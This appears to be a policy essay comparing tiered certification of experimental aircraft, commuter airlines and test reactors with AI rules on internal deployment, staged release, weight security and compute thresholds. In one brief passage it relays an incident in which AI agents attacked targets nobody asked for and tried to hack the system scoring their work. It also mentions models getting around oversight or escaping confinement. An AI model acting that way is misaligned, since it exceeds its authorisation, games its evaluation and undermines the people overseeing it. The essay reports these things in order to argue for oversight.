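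An aircraft counts as amateur-built only if people built the "major portion" of it solely for their own education or recreation. Builders call this the 51 per cent rule. Most now start from a commercial kit, which must leave them more than half of the fabrication and assembly tasks (NTSB, *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft*, 2012). The applicant gives the FAA a builder's log and a notarised statement of eligibility (FAA, *Airworthiness Certification for Amateur-Built Aircraft*). The rule stops factories from selling finished aircraft that have never met a design standard, but it doesn't make any particular aircraft safer.

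### What the certificate forbids

A new experimental aircraft must stay inside an area that the FAA assigns until its operator has shown that it is controllable at all its normal speeds and in all the manoeuvres it will perform, and that it has no hazardous characteristics (eCFR). Test flights must take place over open water or sparsely populated land with little air traffic. For amateur-built aircraft, this stage is called Phase I, and the builder may not carry passengers during it. It has commonly lasted 25 flight hours for aircraft with an approved combination of engine and propeller, and 40 for others.

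Phase II begins when the builder certifies in the aircraft's logbook that testing is complete. The pilot may then carry passengers, but must tell them that the aircraft is experimental. Flights must be in daylight and good visibility unless the FAA authorises otherwise. The aircraft can't be used for paid flights, such as airline or charter services, except for some flight training.

The rules also forbid flight over densely populated areas without FAA authorisation. But the standard conditions that the FAA attaches to a certificate permit such flights in most situations, according to *Are homebuilt aircraft allowed to operate over densely populated areas?* from the Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA), which represents amateur builders. A pilot may cross a city to take off or land, or at any time when high enough to glide clear of people after an engine failure.

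The public is therefore much more exposed in Phase II than in Phase I, although the FAA still hasn't approved the design. When the NTSB wrote its study, the FAA inspected each amateur-built aircraft once, after completion, and did not require the builder to submit a flight-test plan or test results.

### The accident record

In 2011, amateur-built aircraft were involved in 21 per cent of fatal accidents in US general aviation, which is roughly all civil flying except airlines and charter. The table compares this with their share of the fleet and of flying, and includes more recent figures.

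| Aircraft | Share of fleet | Share of hours | Share of fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur-built, 2011 (fleet and hours from 2010) | Nearly 10% | 4% | 21% |
| Amateur-built, fiscal 2024 | No separate figure | No separate figure | About 15% |
| All experimental, 2024 | 14% | 6% | About 19% |

The 2024 shares combine several sources. Wood (2026), in *GA*, reports fleet size and flight hours from an FAA survey, which groups experimental aircraft with factory-built light-sport ones. The EAA's initial count was 37 fatal accidents in experimental aircraft, 29 of them in amateur-built ones. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) estimates 195 fatal accidents for all of general aviation.

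The NTSB found that amateur-built aircraft had, on average, about four times the fatal accident rate per hour of similar aircraft, mostly small piston aeroplanes, from 2001 to 2010. The 2011 shares suggest they were about six times as dangerous per hour as the rest of general aviation, but that group includes business jets with professional crews. The 2024 figures give roughly 2.1 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for experimental aircraft, about three times the FAA's figure of 0.68 for general aviation as a whole.

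Fatal accidents in amateur-built aircraft have fallen by more than 25 per cent over the past decade (EAA, 2026). There were 29 again in fiscal 2025. The total for all experimental aircraft that year was 42, one below the FAA's limit, which it sets from the average of the previous three years (GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer*, 2026). The FAA judges progress in experimental aviation by the number of accidents, not the rate, and the number can fall simply because people fly less. The EAA's vice president, Sean Elliott, says that, in the FAA's view, accidents have fallen even as flight hours rose, but the survey that Wood reports shows that hours in the combined category fell by about 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024.

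The lack of a certified design seems to explain only part of the higher accident rate of amateur-built aircraft. *Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation* (2025) reports that from 1989 to 2023, these aircraft had twice as many fatal accidents caused by equipment failure as the record of type-certified aircraft would predict. The airframe failed most often, usually because of a mistake in building it. But equipment failure causes only about 8 per cent of fatal accidents in general aviation.

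Suppose the figure is 8 per cent for certified aircraft and 16 per cent for amateur-built ones, and amateur-built aircraft have four times as many fatal accidents per hour. Making their equipment as reliable as that of certified aircraft would reduce the ratio from 4 to about 3.4. This may understate the effect of design. The researchers searched accident reports for terms such as "fatigue" and "corrosion", which could miss an engine that stopped because of a badly designed fuel system. The NTSB thought that requiring a fuel system test could prevent many engine failures.

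Unfamiliarity is probably a larger factor. Pilots in amateur-built accidents had at least as much total flying experience as other pilots, but much less in the type of aircraft they were flying. Of the 224 amateur-built accidents in 2011, 32 happened during Phase I, when the limits barred passengers and kept the aircraft away from most bystanders. Another 14 happened on a new owner's first flight in a used aircraft. The aircraft had usually left Phase I by then, although the pilot was new to it.

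The main people at risk in an experimental aircraft are the pilot, who often built it, and passengers who have been warned. That makes the higher accident rate easier to defend than it would be for an airline.

### New models start with the most access

US law limits the use of even the simplest aircraft. An ultralight with one seat and an empty weight below 254 pounds needs no airworthiness certificate, and its pilot needs no licence. But the pilot may fly it only for recreation, in daylight, and away from towns and crowds.

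Under the US frontier laws, the developer of a model below the compute threshold usually doesn't have to prove that the model is safe or limit its use. The developer can offer it to millions of people on the first day without testing it for dangerous abilities. The EU's AI Act restricts certain uses of AI, such as hiring, based on the system's purpose rather than its training compute, but those restrictions don't relax as people learn more about the model.

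The least understood AI models are usually the newest ones inside the leading laboratories. A prototype aircraft first flies over empty land and is allowed over busier areas as evidence about it accumulates. A new AI model, by contrast, may start by writing code on its developer's systems, running experiments and helping to build its successor. Few people use it at this stage, but a mistake or an act of sabotage could affect some of the most sensitive computers it will ever have access to.

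This order has an advantage, because staff can monitor an internal model closely, change its permissions and switch it off. These steps are much harder once thousands of companies depend on the model. Internal use can therefore serve as a test phase, but only if the developer restricts the model. A company racing to finish its next model, however, has a reason to give the current one as much access as possible.

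### Research exemptions and sandboxes

The EU's AI Act exempts AI models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. A recital adds that a company's own model generally does not count as on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

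These exemptions reduce the developer's duties, as an experimental certificate does, but require little in return. The developer does not have to disconnect the model from the internet, restrict who uses it or set an end date. The exemptions make sense for a university group studying a small translation model. But for a company with the world's most capable model, the purpose of the work is a poor guide to the danger, just as the NRC's commercial test is a poor guide to the danger of a reactor. The developer of a model with systemic risk may still have to notify the Commission before training ends.

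The Act's exemption for research before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and its rules for such testing are closer to aviation's. Before a developer can test certain high-risk systems this way, such as software that screens job applicants, a national authority must approve the test plan. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for six more. The people involved must normally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

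A developer can also join a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a national authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system for a limited time. The developer and the authority agree on a plan in advance. If the developer follows it and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority won't fine the developer for breaking the Act during the trial, but the developer remains liable for harm to other people. The authority can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk that can't be reduced.

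The sandbox offers lighter enforcement in exchange for limited exposure. It works best when the possible harm is limited to the people in the trial. If hiring software wrongly rejects 200 applicants, the employer can reconsider all 200. If a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, it harms people who never agreed to take part, and nobody can reverse that harm. The sandbox was designed mainly for products like the hiring software.

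### Rules for models inside the laboratory

California's SB 53 addresses internal use directly, but only for large frontier developers. Their safety frameworks must cover catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. These developers must also describe how they review the risks and their safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. They must send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

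The state learns something about the danger, but it doesn't confine the model to a test area, as a regulator does with a new experimental aircraft. The company decides how much access to give the model and when to expand it. An amateur builder with the same freedom could make a first flight over a city after writing down why this seemed acceptable.

The SAFE AI Act draft would go much further by having government evaluators test models before internal deployment. In one respect this is stricter than the experimental certificate, because the FAA lets an aircraft fly to find out whether it is controllable. Evaluators would likewise have to run a model to test it, so such a law would need to distinguish a restricted testing period from ordinary internal use and specify what the model may connect to during that period.

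In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a small version of such a period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), announced that the company would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more capable. The wait targets the use that worries Amodei most, which is building a stronger model with the help of one that nobody yet understands.

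Fourteen days is enough time for some useful tests. A model writing 100 tokens a second nonstop produces about 120 million tokens in that time, more than twice AISI's larger budget for a cyber task. Testers can also run many copies at once. But the longest tasks could need far more tokens, and some problems may appear only after staff have used a model for months.

The wait also ends after a fixed number of days, whereas an aircraft in Phase I leaves its assigned area when its builder certifies that it is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics. A sensible company would extend the wait if testers found something alarming, but no law requires it to. The wait covers only one type of internal use, and competitors are free to ignore it.

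Amodei wants Congress to impose broader rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his five principles for legislation, which include outside testing, evaluators inside companies with access similar to employees', and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such evaluators could check whether staff were respecting a test period, whereas the FAA's single inspection of a finished aircraft cannot show how the builder will fly it.

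### Release to selected users

A developer can also limit exposure after testing by giving a model to a few customers first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), though such a pause still allows access for selected users.

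This resembles the move from Phase I to Phase II. The developer knows who the users are, can record what they do and cancel their access. The users know the model is unusual. But while passengers in a homebuilt aeroplane accept most of the risk themselves, a bank that agrees to try a powerful model cannot consent on behalf of everyone the model might affect.

Restricting access also has drawbacks. A small group of users may not discover the problems that millions would. If the model is good at finding security flaws, the organisations left out have to defend themselves without it. A developer choosing its own testers may prefer its largest customers, whereas a regulator could require it to include hospitals or small software projects.

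Staged release does little to limit access once others can build an equivalent model. In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading text. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. By August, however, two recent Brown University graduates had trained and published their own version of the full-size model. OpenAI's delay did no harm in this case, and it gave researchers time to study the smaller versions.

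### How far anyone can confine a model

Physics helps to keep a test aircraft in its area. If the engine fails at 3,000 feet and the aircraft can glide ten feet forward for each foot of height it loses, it will land within about nine kilometres. Physics also helps to limit how far harm can spread from a research reactor, which is why the melted fuel at NIST did so little harm outside the building.

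Model weights are much harder to contain because they are data. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The developer could not monitor the copy or switch it off.

A developer can make this much harder by limiting outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights. At one megabit a second, the same theft takes about 93 days, which gives staff a good chance of noticing. Anthropic began using limits on outgoing traffic in 2025. The developer must also stop people from carrying the weights out on a drive, and must protect the system that enforces the limit. These protections must be in place before training ends, because partly trained weights are worth stealing too.

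Even if nobody copies it, an internal model can also affect the outside world, for example by using a web browser to contact other people's computers. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) relays Amodei's account of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system scoring their work. Removing internet access would block the most direct route, but hidden faults could still spread if staff put code the model wrote into a product or use its output to train another model.

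Confinement still has some use. A developer can run a new model on isolated computers, deny it passwords, have people review its code and keep its output away from other models until testing is finished. It can also monitor every use of the model that involves tools, as OpenAI did with Astra. The FAA's separation is also imperfect, since it lets experimental aircraft fly over cities.

The FAA can let an amateur-built aircraft fly for decades without full proof of its design because any one aircraft can do little harm. A light aircraft that strays over a town can kill a few people, and the FAA can ground it the next day. A dangerous AI model that escapes, however, can be copied indefinitely. For a highly capable model, confinement is therefore a much better reason to postpone the proof for a few weeks of testing than to waive it permanently.

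## How do designers and developers respond to the lines between tiers?

Few manufacturers want to stay on an experimental certificate. They want the least strict permanent tier that lets them sell the product, and they know its limits before they start designing. Regulators often intend manufacturers to design to those limits. For example, a manufacturer that leaves out seats to qualify for less strict requirements also reduces the number of people a crash can kill. Designing to a limit becomes avoidance when the product qualifies for the less strict requirements but is as dangerous as products in the stricter tier.

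### Aircraft built to the limit

Since 1953, US rules have classed an aeroplane as small if its maximum take-off weight is 12,500 pounds or less. The FAA's *Commuter Operations and General Certification and Operations Requirements* (1995) recounts that operators could use small aeroplanes as air taxis, carrying fewer than ten passengers on demand. The rules for these flights became Part 135, which is generally less restrictive than Part 121, the operating rules for airlines. (Both cover how a company flies and maintains its aircraft, not the design.)

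The Beechcraft King Air 200, a twin-engine turboprop from the 1970s, has a maximum take-off weight of exactly 12,500 pounds. Pilots of anything heavier need a type rating, a separate qualification for that model. The larger King Air 350 can take off at 15,000 pounds, so its pilots need the rating.

In the late 1960s, manufacturers began to build aeroplanes that weighed no more than 12,500 pounds but could carry nearly 20 passengers. The Swearingen Metro II, for instance, carried 19 and weighed 12,500 pounds fully loaded. The FAA began to allow heavier aircraft of this kind in 1979, and later versions of the Metro grew to 16,500 pounds. The weight limit, more than the engineering, had probably kept the earlier versions lighter.

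These aircraft defeated part of the purpose of the weight limit. The rule-makers had expected small aeroplanes to be air taxis carrying a handful of passengers, but designers fitted in roughly twice as many without exceeding the limit. Some operators then used the aircraft to run something close to an airline service under the air-taxi rules.

In 1987 the FAA created a commuter category with limits of 19 passenger seats and 19,000 pounds, which are still the outer limits of Part 23. Beechcraft's 1900D has 19 seats. Cessna's SkyCourier, certified in 2022, has 19 seats in its passenger version and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds. A twentieth seat would move either design into Part 25 and require airlines to carry a flight attendant. Stopping at 19 seats is closer to how the tiers are meant to work, because the seat limit directly caps the number of passengers in a crash.

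### The 1995 commuter rule

After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, large carriers stopped serving many small towns, and commuter airlines took their place. By 1993, airlines flying aircraft with 60 or fewer seats carried more than 50 million passengers a year, about half of them under Part 135. Many passengers had booked with a major airline and found that a smaller partner flew one leg of the trip.

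The FAA had tightened Part 135 several times, and the commuter accident rate per departure in 1993 was a quarter of the 1980 rate, but it was still higher than the rate for domestic airlines under Part 121. Between December 1993 and December 1994, commuter aircraft crashed at Hibbing in Minnesota, Columbus in Ohio and Raleigh-Durham in North Carolina, killing 38 people. In November 1994 the NTSB concluded that Part 135 had not kept pace with the industry. It recommended airline rules for scheduled flights in aircraft with 20 or more seats and, where possible, the same or equivalent rules for those with 10 to 19.

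A December 1995 FAA rule moved scheduled passenger flights in aircraft with 10 to 30 seats, and scheduled flights in jets of any size, to Part 121. According to FlightGlobal, many regional airlines had to add weather radar, safety officers, certificated dispatchers and standard de-icing programmes. The FAA relaxed some equipment requirements that smaller aircraft could not reasonably meet, and gave airlines longer to comply with others.

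The FAA could make the case for the change without proving that every commuter airline was unsafe, because it found that some differences between the two sets of rules had nothing to do with aircraft size or type of operation. A small aeroplane may need different equipment from a large one, but its size is no reason to give passengers less safety information.

The rule also made nine seats more attractive, because propeller aircraft with nine or fewer could keep flying scheduled routes under Part 135. Cape Air, a commuter airline based in Massachusetts, later helped the Italian manufacturer Tecnam develop the P2012, which has nine passenger seats.

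### Airline flights under charter rules

The 1995 rule applied only to scheduled flights. JSX, a US carrier, offers what looks like airline service but operates under Part 135. Schlappig (2026), in *Why JSX Just Bought New Pacific Airlines, The Strange, Failed 757 Startup*, explains that one JSX subsidiary sells the tickets and another operates the flights, which makes each flight legally a charter, even though the 30 or so passengers don't know one another. JSX has nearly 60 aircraft, mostly Embraer jets that airlines usually fit with 37 or 50 seats.

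The FAA's *Revisions to the Regulatory Definitions of "On-Demand Operation", "Supplemental Operation"* (2023) describes the exception that makes this possible. A flight normally counts as scheduled if the operator advertises the places and departure time in advance. But the FAA's definitions exclude public charters, a category the Department of Transportation created for economic regulation. If a public charter uses an aircraft with 30 or fewer seats, even a jet, the operator may treat it as an on-demand flight.

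Travel Weekly's *FAA will craft regulations for public air charters* lists some of the duties this removes. Airline pilots generally need 1,500 hours of flying experience and must retire at 65, but neither rule applies to pilots on these charters. Passengers also skip standard airport security screening.

The FAA said in August 2023 that some of these flights appeared "essentially indistinguishable" from airline flights, and that it intended to reconsider the exception. About 60,000 people and organisations commented. In June 2024 the FAA (2024) announced that it would propose a rule to make public charters follow the same criteria as other flights. It also said it would study a new type of permission for scheduled Part 135 flights in aircraft with 10 to 30 seats, partly to help small towns keep air service.

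JSX called the proposal a "lobbying-inspired" barrier to entry, according to Flying's *FAA Moves to Restrict Public Charter Flights*. NBAA's *Aviation Groups Question Regulatory Overhaul for Flights Vital to Underserved Communities* gives the industry's argument that charter flights had grown without any major incidents. That record is reassuring but limited evidence of safety. A fleet of 60 aircraft, each making four flights a day, would make about 88,000 flights a year. At one fatal accident per million flights, a poor rate for a modern airline, it would have one about every eleven years.

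The 30-seat limit has some safety value, since a jet with 30 passengers puts fewer people at risk than the same jet with 50. But to be exempt from airline rules, a flight must also be a charter, and selling the tickets through a separate subsidiary doesn't make a crash less likely. JSX complies with the law, but the exception lets it avoid duties that Congress and the FAA impose on other carriers doing much the same thing.

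The FAA has not closed the exception. Eckert Seamans' *DOT and FAA Consider Part 380 Definitional Rulemaking* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the government listed the change as a "long-term" action. The Department of Transportation authorised a charter subsidiary of the regional airline SkyWest over objections from the pilots' union, and declined to decide whether such flights were really scheduled. The U.S. Congress' *Safe Flights for Passengers and Flight Crews Act* (2026), a House bill introduced in February, would direct the FAA to stop treating public charters as on-demand operations.

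JSX has prepared for either outcome. In August 2026 it acquired New Pacific Airlines, a bankrupt carrier that held a Part 121 certificate, and has since applied to use the certificate for flights with more seats, according to Cedar News' *JSX acquires bankrupt airline with plans to restart service* (2026). Schlappig thinks this was a cheap way to get the certificate and a hedge against a crackdown on charters. Boynton and Warwick report in *Risk And Reward For AAM In FAA's Public Charter Rethink* that JSX has also signed a letter of intent to buy hybrid-electric aircraft, including the 30-seat Heart ES-30. A 30-seat aircraft suits the exception well, but this doesn't show that Heart chose the size because of it.

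### Test reactors on the way to power plants

Reactor developers can start in a lighter tier by building a test reactor first. Kairos Power is developing a commercial reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt. In September 2021 it applied to build Hermes, a 35 MW test reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that would not generate electricity. NucNet's *Green light from NRC a major boost for California-based reactor company* reports that Kairos will use Hermes to inform the design of its commercial reactor.

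The NRC treated Hermes as a testing facility under section 104 of the Atomic Energy Act, so the application still required a hearing, an environmental impact statement and a review by a panel of outside experts. The agency issued the construction permit in December 2023.

Hermes is a good example of a tier working as intended. It lets Kairos learn how its fuel, coolant and construction methods behave in a reactor that holds much less radioactive material than a large power station. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Kairos also took time to try out new construction techniques on non-nuclear structures before using them on Hermes, which contributed to a delay. The NRC has moved the deadline for completing construction from December 2026 to April 2029.

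Kairos's vice president of regulatory affairs, Peter Hastings, also says in Nuclear Engineering International's *Hermes 2 reactor approved for construction* that the licensing basis from the company's first permits will carry forward to future applications. This saves time when the evidence doesn't depend on the reactor's size, such as evidence of how the fuel holds in fission products at a given temperature. But it would be a mistake to reuse a conclusion that was acceptable only because Hermes is small, since a cooling system that can handle the decay heat from a 35 MW reactor might not handle the heat from one ten times as powerful.

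The second project is harder to classify because its test reactors would also generate electricity. The NRC's *Hermes 2* describes a pair of "low-power test reactors", and the agency issued permits for them in November 2024, 16 months after Kairos applied. Together they would generate about 20 MW of electricity, according to Power Magazine. In August 2025 Kairos agreed to supply up to 50 MW from a revised version of the plant to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. The plant can keep a section 104 licence only if no more than half of its annual cost goes on producing energy for sale.

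Some developers have gone outside the NRC's tiers. The Department of Energy can authorise certain reactors under its own safety process, and for decades did so mainly at its national laboratories. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to start a pilot programme for privately built test reactors at other sites, with a target of three sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from 10 companies, including Aalo Atomics, Oklo and Valar Atomics. In a related order, Trump told the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the department had already tested.

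The 1974 law that created the NRC restricts this route. The NRC must license even a demonstration reactor that belongs to the department if the reactor's purpose is to show that the design is suitable for commercial use. A developer in the pilot programme therefore has to describe its reactor as research, although the company exists to sell reactors and hopes the results will help it get a commercial licence.

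Whether the department's route counts as avoidance depends mostly on how good its reviews are. A small reactor on a remote site, with a full safety analysis and independent reviewers, could be as safe under the department as under the NRC. But the department has been told to get reactors running quickly, and Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The results will also be weaker evidence for a commercial licence if the NRC has to accept the department's conclusions without checking them.

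### What counts as training compute

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends partly on which computation the law counts. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total under California's SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, because the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the law's threshold of 10^26.

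The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training but doesn't define it in detail. The European Commission's research centre published a study by outside experts, which is not the Commission's official position. In it, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to adjusting the finished model's weights, unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. A developer that wants to leave something out would have to show that it meets those criteria.

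Erben and colleagues describe two ways to calculate the total. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the training time. For example, 10,000 H100 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations if they run at 40 per cent of that speed for 60 days.

The other method uses the size of the model and the amount of data. For a common type of language model, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. This is three times as many as running the finished model, because training also involves calculating how to adjust the weights. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.0 × 10^25 operations. The study recommends that developers report both figures, since a large gap between them would suggest an error or a false report.

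Both methods work best for one large training run of a familiar kind. According to the study, no standard method covers every model design, and it is becoming harder to decide where one model ends and the next begins. Developers update models often, merge them and use them to produce training data for others.

A developer can also deliberately avoid a training-compute threshold. Erben and colleagues warn that each new definition creates an incentive to meet its wording while defeating its purpose.

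### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, also raise the question of who is responsible after someone modifies them. Suppose company A trains an open model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and company B fine-tunes it to answer questions about tax law, using 2 × 10^24. The finished model took 1.52 × 10^26 operations to train, about 99 per cent of them in A's training run.

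The model exceeds California's threshold if the two amounts are added together. But SB 53 regulates developers that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the law's definition also refers to the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. B used only a fiftieth of the threshold, so the most natural reading is that it is not a frontier developer.

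SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the bill, objects that this plainly covers the original developer's own changes but leaves it unclear what happens when an unaffiliated company modifies the model. If that company turned it into a tax model, for example, it would make little sense for the original developer to report on a version it may never have seen.

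California's earlier bill, SB 1047, dealt with this more explicitly. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* records that a copy of a covered model still counted as a "derivative" of the original if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer kept some responsibility for derivatives. Companies that release open models objected that they could not control what others did with the weights.

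The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a proportion instead. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with duties of its own, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Company B that threshold is 5 × 10^25 operations, and it has used 4 per cent of that amount.

The table shows how the two laws would probably treat B if it did more training on A's model.

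| Operations used by B | Share of A's total | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | 1.3% | No duties as a model provider | Not a frontier developer |
| 6 × 10^25 | 40% | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Not a frontier developer |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 80% | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer |

The EU's rule applies to B before California's does in this example, but the order reverses for very large models. If A had used 6 × 10^26 operations, B could use up to 2 × 10^26, twice California's threshold, before it became a provider in the EU.

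The guidelines also say that a company that doesn't know how much compute went into the original model, and can't estimate it, should use a third of the relevant legal threshold as its limit. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If A kept its total secret, B's limit would therefore fall from 5 × 10^25 to a fifteenth of that, even though B's work on the model would be the same.

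Very few companies will use a third of the original training compute, because fine-tuning usually takes far less. The rule spares thousands of small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it measures the compute used to change a model rather than the effect of the change. A modest amount of training on biology could matter more than a much larger amount on tax law. A companion study from the Commission's research centre proposes treating a modified model as new if its behaviour has changed enough. This would cost more than counting operations, because someone would have to test the model before and after the change.

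### Closing the gaps

Using several criteria can prevent avoidance, but the effect depends on how the law combines them. An aeroplane leaves Part 23 if it exceeds either the seat limit or the weight limit, so a designer can't escape the stricter rules by staying under only one. The 1995 commuter rule similarly covered scheduled aircraft that had at least ten seats or were jets. The NRC's old definition of a test reactor covered reactors above 10 MW, or above 1 MW if they had certain risky features.

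By contrast, most of the requirements in California's SB 53 apply only to developers that cross both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company can therefore leave the stricter tier by falling below either one. A legislature worried about avoidance should join its criteria with "or", although the law will then cover more harmless cases.

A rule can also apply regardless of a company's formal structure. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue (Clifford Chance, 2025), so a large company can't reach the lighter tier by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. The FAA's charter exception, by contrast, lets two related companies get lighter duties by dividing one airline service between them. If the exception were removed, the FAA would judge the service by what the flights are like instead of who sells the tickets.

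Regulators can't anticipate every case when they write definitions, so the NRC can also reclassify individual reactors, and the European Commission can reclassify individual AI models. SB 53 gives California's officials no equivalent power over a single model. The FAA has discretion over many things, but it can't declare that JSX's flights are scheduled while its own definitions exclude public charters from that category.

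A regulator can use discretion only in cases it notices. Aeroplane manufacturers publish maximum weights, so anyone can see when one is exactly 12,500 pounds. Many AI models with compute totals just below 10^26 would be an equally useful warning, but developers seldom publish their totals. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less compute than that, but this doesn't show that it was avoiding the threshold, since any developer would like to spend less on training a good model. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. This check could expose a false total, but it would also flag companies that had found a better algorithm.

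## Who can move a threshold, and how quickly?

Officials can use discretion when a few products land in the wrong tier, but if many do, they have to move the threshold itself. In aviation and nuclear power this has often taken three to eight years, which is far too slow for AI if training methods keep improving at anything like their recent rate. AI legislators have looked for quicker ways to adjust their thresholds, with mixed results.

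### How long the FAA and the NRC take

The FAA's rewrite of Part 23 began with a study, published in July 2009, of how the agency certified small aeroplanes. An advisory committee started work in 2011 and reported in 2013. Later that year Congress passed the Small Airplane Revitalization Act, which gave the FAA until 15 December 2015 to finish. The FAA published its proposal three months after that deadline and its final rule at the end of 2016. The new seat and speed tiers took effect eight years after the study.

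| Change | Starting point | Formal proposal | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 23 rewrite | FAA study, July 2009 | March 2016 | August 2017 | 8 years |
| MOSAIC, for light-sport aircraft | FAA proposal, July 2023 | July 2023 | October 2025 for pilots, July 2026 for aircraft | 3 years |
| End of the 10 MW line for research reactors | NRC proposal, March 2017 | March 2017 | January 2025 | Nearly 8 years |
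| Part 53, for new reactor designs | Act of Congress, January 2019 | October 2024 | April 2026 | 7 years |
| Rewrite under Executive Order 14300 | Presidential order, May 2025 | Due February 2026 | Final rules due November 2026 | 18 months, as planned |

The totals for MOSAIC and the 10 MW line leave out work done before the rules were proposed. The 10 MW line is the closest parallel to a compute threshold, because the NRC was replacing a single number with a better test. The agency needed nearly eight years, even though the old number had no documented basis to defend.

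Congress gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write Part 53. NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft in March 2023, and the commissioners took a year to respond with changes. The agency still finished the rule 20 months early.

President Trump set a much faster pace in Executive Order 14300, which he signed on 23 May 2025. He ordered the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole, with proposals due within nine months and final rules within 18, by 23 November 2026. Part 53, which was already at the proposal stage when he signed the order, took effect within those 18 months. The NRC spent about five times as long on its research-reactor rule alone, and the shorter schedule for the whole rulebook leaves outsiders much less time to find mistakes.

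US agencies normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the important ones and estimate the costs before they change a rule. If they skip a step, a court may strike the rule down. These steps slow changes down, but some of the delay is useful. For example, Garmin's comment on Part 23 led the FAA to fix a definition that would have classed some fast aeroplanes as slow.

Regulators move thresholds faster after fatal accidents. The FAA moved commuter airlines to stricter operating rules in December 1995, only 13 months after the NTSB recommended it. The FAA and the NRC can also act against a single aircraft design or nuclear plant without changing the tiers. In March 2019 the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash.

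### What happens to a compute threshold in the meantime

Even the 18-month timetable of Executive Order 14300 would be slow for AI. Ho and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves sixfold each year, so after 18 months developers could get about 15 times as much from each operation. A regulator who started with a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to lower it to about 7 × 10^24 to cover equally capable models.

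The pace may also be increasing. AP (2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thinks much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the doubling is a rough judgement. If training efficiency also improved twice as fast, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in less than eight months.

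### The European Commission's power

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by a delegated act, which lets it change limited parts of a law without passing a new one. It must consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and can extend this period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

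Drafting takes time too, but the formal wait is short enough to keep up with AI reasonably well. At the sixfold rate, efficiency improves about 2.4-fold in six months. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, but the figure is still 10^25, more than two years after the Act entered into force in August 2024.

The Commission can change its guidelines more easily, including the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models and the one-third rule for modified ones. Neither Parliament nor the Council can veto them. But the guidelines have weaker legal force, since a court can interpret the Act differently.

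### Federal thresholds in the United States

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The department could therefore raise the 10^26 threshold if cheaper chips brought ordinary models over it, but only Congress could lower it if better algorithms brought dangerous models under it.

Legislators have a fair reason for the restriction, because an agency that can lower its own threshold can keep extending its reach. But lowering the threshold is the more urgent change, and only Congress could make it. The department probably couldn't raise the threshold quickly either, since a change by regulation normally requires notice and comment.

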